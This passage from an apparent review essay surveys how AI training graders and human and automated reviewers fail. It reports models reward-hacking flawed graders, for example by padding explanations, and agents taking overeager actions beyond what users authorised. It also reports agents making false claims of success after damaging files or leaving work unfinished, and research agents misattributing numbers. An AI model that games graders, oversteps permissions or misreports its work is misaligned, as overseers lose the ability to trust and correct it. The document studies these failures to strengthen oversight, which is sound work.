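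*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared using the average score and the lowest score as the reward on medical questions. With the average, the reward approached 1.0 while accuracy fell 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the lowest score, accuracy improved. But when Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score, their model's output collapsed to one sentence. Using the lowest score prevents good steps from making up for a bad one, but it also rewards saying as little as possible.

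Another option is to stop using the process reward before the model learns to exploit it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on both a judge's scores for individual steps and a reward for the finished result. After 30 updates, the step scores kept rising while the results got worse. Fading out the step scores between updates 20 and 30 brought performance on three types of task back to about the level of training on results alone (0.568 against 0.559). On a fourth type, the agent trained this way improved on the untrained agent by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on results alone. The judge's scores were useful early in training, when the agent had not yet adapted to them. All these methods limit the damage a flawed grader can do, whereas training graders to make valid criticisms would address the flaw itself.

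### A task where a program knows the right reasons

In mathematics, researchers can check a final answer exactly but usually have no exact score for the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the right reasons. In this task, a set of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the data are personal. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so the program can try them all.

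A sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features, and it is minimal if no feature can be left out. For example, if a rule blocks all personal data going to public websites, then "the data is personal" and "the destination is a public website" together form a minimal sufficient reason for blocking such a request. A model had to explain each decision in a few sentences, and its true score depended on the features it cited. Precision (P) is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall (R) is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The true score is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for being too long or stating the wrong decision.

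The researchers then made seven degraded graders and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each. To measure each grader's selection error, they showed it pairs of explanations with different true scores and calculated the share in which it preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half. A perfect grader has an error of 0, and one that gives every explanation the same score has an error of 0.5. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training.

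| What the grader does | Selection error | Average bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the exact score | 0 | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.04 | slightly too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.07 | too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Has a language model pick out the cited features | 0.09 | too low | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
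| Scores recall only | 0.19 | too high | 0.692 |
| Scores whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.21 | too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | too high | 0.714 |

The sufficiency grader shows most clearly how a model can exploit a grader. At the end of the first training run, the grader's score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, because adding features can never make a sufficient set insufficient. One late explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8, or 0.375, and its recall was 1, so its true score was 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.55, but the grader gave it a perfect score. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor that tracked only their length would have missed the change.

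The grader that checked only the decision failed in another way. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so usually every answer in a group got full marks and none scored above the average. This left nothing to reinforce in 137 of 150 training steps. The grader checked decisions accurately but provided almost no check on the reasons, and the model learned almost nothing from it.

The outdated rules often produced the wrong score but did little harm, because they usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and this kind of training depends mainly on the ranking within each group.

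### Auditing a grader before training

Measuring selection error requires only a set of test explanations, so it can reveal problems before anyone trains a model. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 requests. Some were faithful. Others gave half the reason, cited every feature, stated only the decision, stated the wrong decision, or cited only irrelevant features. The researchers recorded how often a grader preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low on average.

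They summarise the harm done by a grader as

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the answers' scores differed, so that the model could learn something. A short trial run is enough to estimate u. In the first set of runs, β was 1.81 for graders that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204.

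Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula after those runs, so this close match is not a prediction. When they rebuilt the experiment with different software, the formula predicted a damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency grader, but the actual figure was 0.084. Damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 over ten new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations, including the model's numerical precision and the number of parameters they trained, but none accounted for the difference.

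The direction of the effect did replicate. The sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the model cited more features each time. The new runs also seem to strengthen the claim that graders with a high bias are more dangerous. Originally, the grader that misread 15% of features did about as much damage as the sufficiency grader. In the matched runs with the new software, its damage was 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.08 to 0.09 for the sufficiency grader. The audit is therefore useful for ranking graders and spotting dangerous ones, but not for estimating how much harm they will do.

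The test also has to transfer to real rules. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated it on 14 public access policies, and the graders made similar selection errors. But they could not confirm the predictions through training, because the model already did so well on these simpler policies that it learned nothing from most training steps.

The language model grader, Claude Haiku, produced an encouraging result. It had seemed too generous during training, and the researchers informally expected the model being trained to exploit it. The audit instead found a low selection error and a slightly low bias, and the run ended level with the one that used the exact reward. Haiku only listed the features that each explanation cited, and a program calculated the rest of the score, so the result shows little about language models that judge the reasoning themselves.

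### Which flaw a model will find

A grader's flaw does no harm in training if the model never triggers it, so Lyu and colleagues audited the model as well as the grader. Their graders were language models that compare an answer with the correct one, and some were known to accept certain worthless replies. For each kind of worthless reply, the researchers multiplied how often the model writes it by how often the grader accepts it. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of undeserved rewards at each training step.

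Suppose the model writes 256 answers per training step. If 4% of them are worthless in one particular way and the judge accepts 60% of those, the model gets about six undeserved rewards. If another 0.3% are worthless in a different way and the judge accepts 90% of those, the model gets less than one more on average. The model will therefore probably exploit the first flaw, even though the second is the judge's worst.

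In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model started with the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. The judge's general accuracy also predicted exploitation poorly. A judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, was exploited in one.

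The model almost never wrote worthless replies on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce some, which made the conditions artificial. Without that training, it exploited no flaws in 300 steps. The experiments are good evidence about which flaw comes first, but they don't show how often exploitation arises naturally.

### Larger and newer graders

Most of the graders in these experiments are small, and many date from 2024 or early 2025. Wang compared judges of different sizes by setting each to accept 80% of right answers before training, then measuring how many wrong answers it rejected. The figures below are for the 0.5B model's answers.

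| Judge | Detection rate before training | Detection rate in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 53% |
| Llama 3B | 55% | 9% |
| Llama 8B | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 57% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73% | 11% |

Within each family, the larger judge held up better, but size alone did not determine how well a judge did, since the Qwen and OLMo-2 judges differed at 7B. The judges did not change during training. The smallest ones were weak checks at the start and stopped providing any real check because the model learned to write answers they could not assess. A detection rate measured on ordinary work can therefore greatly overstate how much a grader will catch in work by a model trained against it.

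Most of the wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the 1.5B model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen 7B judge accepted it with a score of 0.82. The judge had to answer yes or no immediately, and one that could add up the numbers first would probably have caught the error.

Judges that reason before deciding may therefore do much better, but the evidence is mixed. Wang cites a 2026 study by Yixin Liu and colleagues that trained models on tasks without checkable answers. Judges that did not reason were easy to exploit. Models trained against reasoning judges scored well with the study's reference judge, but partly by writing adversarial outputs.

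Newer judges have become resistant to many known tricks. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 kinds of worthless reply on two models released in 2026, without letting them reason at length. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one kind on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the others. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no kind on more than 1.5% of problems. Both judges could see the correct answer, which makes it easier to reject a reply that contains no answer, and the tricks came from tests of earlier judges. Lyu and colleagues did not train a model against Qwen3.8-27B because the known tricks rarely worked on it, so they did not find out whether training would produce a new one.

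## Experiments with human reviewers

Many systems with automated checks still leave the final decision to a person, and experimenters have also tested these human reviewers by planting faults.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers worked through coding sessions with permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

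The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. The classifier blocked 937 commands, 800 of which testers approved, and requiring approval from both would have stopped only 6 more. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed, where a second opinion was most needed.

The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit is the most obvious explanation, but the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may also have included more people who click through quickly. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

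The post gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell how close their checking was to empty. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at that rate, an approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. After 50 prompts, the factor would be 0.97/0.95, or about 1.02, close to the factor of 1 for an empty check. The comparison also leaves out the classifier's false alarms.

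The 13.6% also may not apply directly to working developers. The testers used a special test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own code or data, and a developer may look harder at a command aimed at a production database. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify a new default. It had designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so these commands were probably the kind that the classifier handles best. These limits could narrow the 75-point gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

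### Programs that pass their tests

Reviewers seem to do better when they have to deliver working code and have time to examine it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers each complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's program was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it passed them but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome.

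In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

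### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In other experiments, researchers control when the AI is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. It behaved normally on any other subject.

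Study 1 tested 359 people in a laboratory. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for.

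The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, and people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles. If it had no effect when people didn't open it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of consultations (14.3/0.528). Most of the others who followed it would probably have got the puzzle wrong without it. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove a lack of scrutiny, since someone can think about a tempting answer and still find it convincing.

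The table shows how often people followed the chatbot after opening it. If not following it counts as a rejection, the last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
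| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People quote several different rates from this paper for how often participants accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. These rates count only puzzles where someone opened the chatbot and it was wrong. The rate was 79.8% in Study 1, 73.2% across all the experiments pooled, and 57.9% in the pooled analysis for people who received payment and feedback. If the count includes puzzles where people ignored the chatbot, the Study 1 rate falls to about 42%.

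The 30-second limit lowered unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people no longer followed right answers more often than wrong ones, the pattern expected from an empty check. But the change was not statistically reliable, and some people may have run out of time before entering a right answer.

In Study 1, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, which measured confidence puzzle by puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

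### Declining to answer

A reviewer who can't tell whether something is correct can say so, but people seem less willing to do this once an AI has offered an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, because the AI model nearly always got these wrong.

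Without payment, people who had no AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With AI advice available, they declined between 1% and 6%. They answered 9.2% of all questions correctly with AI advice available, compared with 27.5% without AI. Their confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer cost nothing. In the experiment where participants saw a reminder of this before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. They also asked the AI for help slightly less often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%.

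These paid participants still answered far too many questions. With AI, they got 16% right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Paid participants without AI lost about half a cent per question.

The experiments show that AI advice can stop people from admitting ignorance, but not that those people were unreasonable given what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no feedback showing this. Several leading models answered most of these film questions correctly when the researchers tried them, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust the advice.

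### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people given more time could supervise a model that knew more than they did. The two-choice questions covered law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. Participants knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions and gave their confidence, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before answering again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%.

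The conversations provided some real checking, because on average they multiplied the odds people gave the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Final accuracy was 73% for people who had read both arguments and 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. In an exploratory analysis, however, they found that reading both arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong.

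Recchia and colleagues also examined the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. The judge with the most successful strategy had unusually long conversations. When GPT-3.5 imitated this judge's strategy on new questions, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider, and warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a model that deceives consistently.

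The second experiment allowed much more thorough checking. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They gave one probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after seeing it, and a third after the research. Half also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

The guided group was right 73% of the time and the unguided group 74%. Legal, medical and language experts judged only about 40% of the guiding questions likely to help. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, the research made people more confident in it on average, even among those who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

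Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but an ordinary web search may also mislead non-experts on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare how people research the same questions with and without seeing the AI's answer first.

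Only ten people worked without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was also 73%, so seeing the answers did not clearly lower accuracy on average. But two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the top two did their research, but this did not make it more accurate than simply asking it the question.

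With ten people, the top scores may reflect two unusually good researchers more than the absence of AI. The spread of the scores is more informative. The standard deviation was 12 points in the group without AI and 4 in the unguided group that saw GPT-4's answers. People who mostly accept the same answers tend to get similar scores.

### When deferring is reasonable

None of this shows that people should generally distrust AI answers. In the conversations with GPT-3.5, people would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the model's original answer, but they scored 71% using their own judgment.

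The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's Study 1 was useful on balance, even though it was wrong about half the time. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If people had used a chatbot that was right a fraction q of the time in the same way, their accuracy would have been 31.5% + 39.5% × q, which exceeds 45.8% when q is above about 36%.

In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (2026), Shaw, one of the researchers, acknowledges that surrender can improve both speed and accuracy. Deferring to AI "may be entirely rational" in structured tasks where AI is more accurate than people, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

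A selective version of this strategy can beat the AI. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that, on factual questions, many people answered when they knew the answer and deferred when they didn't. Their evidence is that short conversations led to right answers more often than long ones, though harder questions would also produce longer conversations. If they are right, the advantage came from people knowing things the model didn't, and it will shrink as models learn more.

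A reviewer who accepts every answer from an AI can do well at getting right answers, but is useless as oversight because they don't help anyone find the wrong ones. It is a mistake to treat their approval as a second, independent check.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Payment combined with feedback has the best support. In Shaw and Nave's Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers than the control group did. This means they became more discerning, not just more suspicious, though they still followed most of the wrong answers.

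Payment alone seems weaker. It had only a small effect on people's willingness to say "I don't know", and a possible £6 bonus made no measurable difference in the conversations with GPT-3.5, though that incentive was rather remote because the bonus depended on whether an AI could benefit from imitating the person's strategy. This suggests that feedback accounted for much of the effect in Study 3, but Shaw and Nave always combined it with payment. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, which is rarely the case when a person reviews new work.

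Shaw recommends that people protect their critical thinking by forming their own answer before consulting an AI, but Shaw and Nave's experiments did not test this. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments recorded their own judgment first, and those who then did web research still became more confident in wrong AI answers. Forming an opinion first is therefore not enough, at least for non-experts whose first guesses are little better than chance. It might still help, but Recchia and colleagues could not test that because they had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away.

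Clearer displays can make reviewing faster without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of an agent that browses the web. In early tests, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason not to judge a review tool by how quickly or confidently people use it.

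Asking for approval less often is an obvious response to reviewer fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that asking about every action is less safe than asking about fewer. The simulation used scored actions and had no human participants.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much asking reviewers less often could help. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of them dangerous and equally likely to come at any point, and the reviewer catches a dangerous command 17% of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that. A reviewer who is asked about everything then catches the dangerous command 11% of the time on average. If a filter passes on only 20 prompts and includes the dangerous one 89% of the time, the reviewer catches it about 15% of the time. Asking less often helps in this example, but a fresh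 reviewer who misses 83% of dangerous commands is still a poor safeguard. People might pay more attention if prompts were rare from the start, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

Planted errors could give reviewers the feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks, because whoever plants an error knows the right verdict. They also make faults more common, so approving everything is no longer a good strategy. Most of the evidence from scientific peer review is about measuring reviewers rather than improving them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Short training packages improved reviewers' performance only modestly.

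*Looks Fine to Me* gives some reason for optimism. After programmers saw their results on the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% on the next three. Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group that continued without seeing its results, so practice may explain part of the rise.

Any alertness an error produces may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and across all tasks, an earlier visible failure made no difference. If alertness does fade that quickly, reviewers would need planted errors very often, and each one would add to the decisions that tire them.

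## Records from checks in real use

In real use, a tool logs what the reviewer decided, but usually nobody records whether the decision was right. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users might approve that many because they aren't paying attention, or because they check carefully and the agent rarely does anything wrong.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

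Suppose 300 of 10,000 prompts ask for something the user should refuse. Three very different reviewers would each approve 9,700 prompts:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| As good as Anthropic's paid testers | 13.6% | 2.7% | 259 |
| Empty | 3% | 3% | 291 |

Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell these reviewers apart. If users are about as good as the testers and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

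This estimate combines two different groups, and developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were in a test environment. But developers would have to catch about 89% of dangerous commands for their approvals to be as informative as those of the strict checker in the theory section, whose approvals multiplied the odds by nine.

Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't accept everything it shows them. This makes inattention a more plausible explanation for the 3% rejection rate on permissions. However, a plan is easier to read than a shell command, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. Users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another, so the 39% isn't a detection rate either.

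An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate. The rise to 97% could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent has improved, or that users now see prompts for different actions.

The approval rate also leaves out actions that never led to a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. In these cases there is no human check at all, rather than one that only looks like a check, and the settings at least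 make its absence visible.

### Harm in flagged sessions

A record of harm is more useful than a record of approvals. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

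Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 5,000 with automated review. Automated review would then have more harmful sessions, 120 compared with 63, despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work. The comparison agrees with the experiment on paid testers, which makes it more credible, but it can't establish that automated review cuts harm by more than half.

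### How the automated reviewer goes wrong

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automated reviewer on 10,000 real, harmless actions from its employees' ordinary sessions and 52 real, dangerous ones. The dangerous actions were "overeager", meaning that the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The reviewer first applies a fast yes-or-no filter, and a second stage reasons about anything the filter flags.

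| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Odds of "harmless" after an approval | Odds of "overeager" after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | × 14 | × 11 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | × 5.9 | × 208 |

The odds factors follow from the two error rates. The reasoning stage removed nearly all the false alarms but also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. An approval therefore became weaker evidence that an action was safe, while a block became much stronger evidence that it was dangerous. This tradeoff makes sense for a tool whose false alarms interrupt people, but it would be a poor one where a single missed action could be a disaster.

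In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether it covers this action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

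The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool output, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions.

The 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came only from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test excluded dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

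### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints are another record of failed checks. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub's public issue pages. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

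Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead without review. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Six reports fall into both groups. In most of these failures, the check was missing, often because users had grown tired of answering hundreds of prompts per session.

The uninformative prompts are closer to empty checks. One asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine command that can execute any code hidden in the script. The prompt would have looked the same whether the script was harmless or malicious, so the user could not have told which it was by reading the prompt, however carefully.

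These reports can't show how often review works, because when a user refuses a bad command, nothing breaks and there is usually nothing to report. This selection also affects the finding that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this is known, since users rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

The agents' own accounts would often have been unhelpful. Among cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologised in 21% and made false claims in 11%. In one report, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

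Zhong and colleagues propose showing people what a command did instead of asking them to predict it. Their system holds back all file changes until the user accepts them, and requires approval in advance only for access that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tests with hidden damage, agents that were shown the effects of their commands repaired the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent treated the harmful changes as part of the task. The system still held those changes for the user to review, but that helps only if the user reads the final list of changes more carefully than the original prompts.

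### What practitioners say about their own reviewing

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about attention, which logs don't record. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. People could choose more than one answer.

| Statement about permission requests | Share who chose it |
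|---|---|
| Reads them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Checks which file they name | 31.8% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks writing, deleting or extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The last two rows are the best argument against applying the experiment's 13.6% to everyone. If people save their attention for deletions and surprises, they may approve nearly everything and still catch many of the worst commands. But the testers saw a clearly dangerous command among routine ones, and most approved it. People may believe they would notice such a command, but a survey can't test whether they would.

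Other signs suggest that the answers are too favourable. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably an underestimate. They recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so their respondents may also be unusually interested in how agents work.

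Many practitioners rely on checking an agent's work afterwards. About 74% review its changes by hand, and 62.6% have doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what they expected.

### False claims of finished work

It is reasonable to doubt an agent's claim that it has finished, especially when nobody watches it work. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) measured how often unattended agents said they were done when they weren't. Three control systems each ran 1,050 times, covering 70 programming tasks with three models and five repeats. With StateFlow, 25.05% of runs ended in a false claim of success, compared with 8.10% with Reflexion.

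In Deng's own system, it was 0.95%. This system first turns the goal into a series of stages, each with a check that a computer can run. The agent can report success only after every check has passed. Deng proves that such a report is always true if three assumptions hold: no check passes when the condition it tests is false, the software enforces the rule, and the tested conditions together amount to the whole goal.

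The last condition is the hardest to meet because a model writes the checks. In an earlier round of tests, a weak model wrote a plan that checked for a file called `hellopy.py` when the task required `hello.py`. Another task listed several kinds of unsafe file path that the program had to reject, and the model reduced the list to a single check. The agent then passed the checks and reported success, but its work failed a separate test that it had never seen. A log would have shown nothing missing, because the checks had run.

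A system can also have a low rate of false claims because it reports success less often. In a small pilot, Deng's system produced correct programs for all four tasks but reported success on only two, because time ran out before its final checks. For an unattended job, failing to report a success is usually better than reporting a false one, but a system that never reported success would have a perfect score for avoiding false claims.

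An agent's own tests may be weak evidence even when its program is correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), agents wrote correct programs, but their tests missed subtle interactions between functions. After the researchers introduced 46 faults, a checker that had not seen the agent's earlier work detected more of them than the agent's tests did. Using a checker from another company's model family did not improve detection further. These results give some support to starting a new conversation for review, but not to GitHub's hope that a different model family will detect what the first one missed.

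### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Research agents can misreport their own work. In a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, nine agents each tried to write a follow-up paper to each of 15 scientific studies. A model judge compared each paper with the agent's files, and only 21 of the 135 submissions passed its integrity checks. Kim and colleagues attributed most of the failures to papers that claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

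Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions to see where the numbers came from. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, which the researchers call misattribution. The rest had no source in the files, though some may have come from calculations that the agent didn't save.

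An obvious way to check a paper's numbers is to search the agent's files for each one. This catches invented numbers, but 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones passed. Nearly all correct numbers pass too, so a pass is little evidence that a number is attributed correctly. In one paper, the reported value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a setting, not a result.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. The score is

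shared words / (√all distinct words × √words in the paper's context).

If the paper's context has eight distinct words, the file's label has five, and they share three, there are ten distinct words in total, and the score is 3/(√10 × √8), or about 0.34. A claim must score at least 0.12. It must also score higher than each of ten slightly altered versions of the same number, because in a large file a wrong number can match a plausible label by chance.

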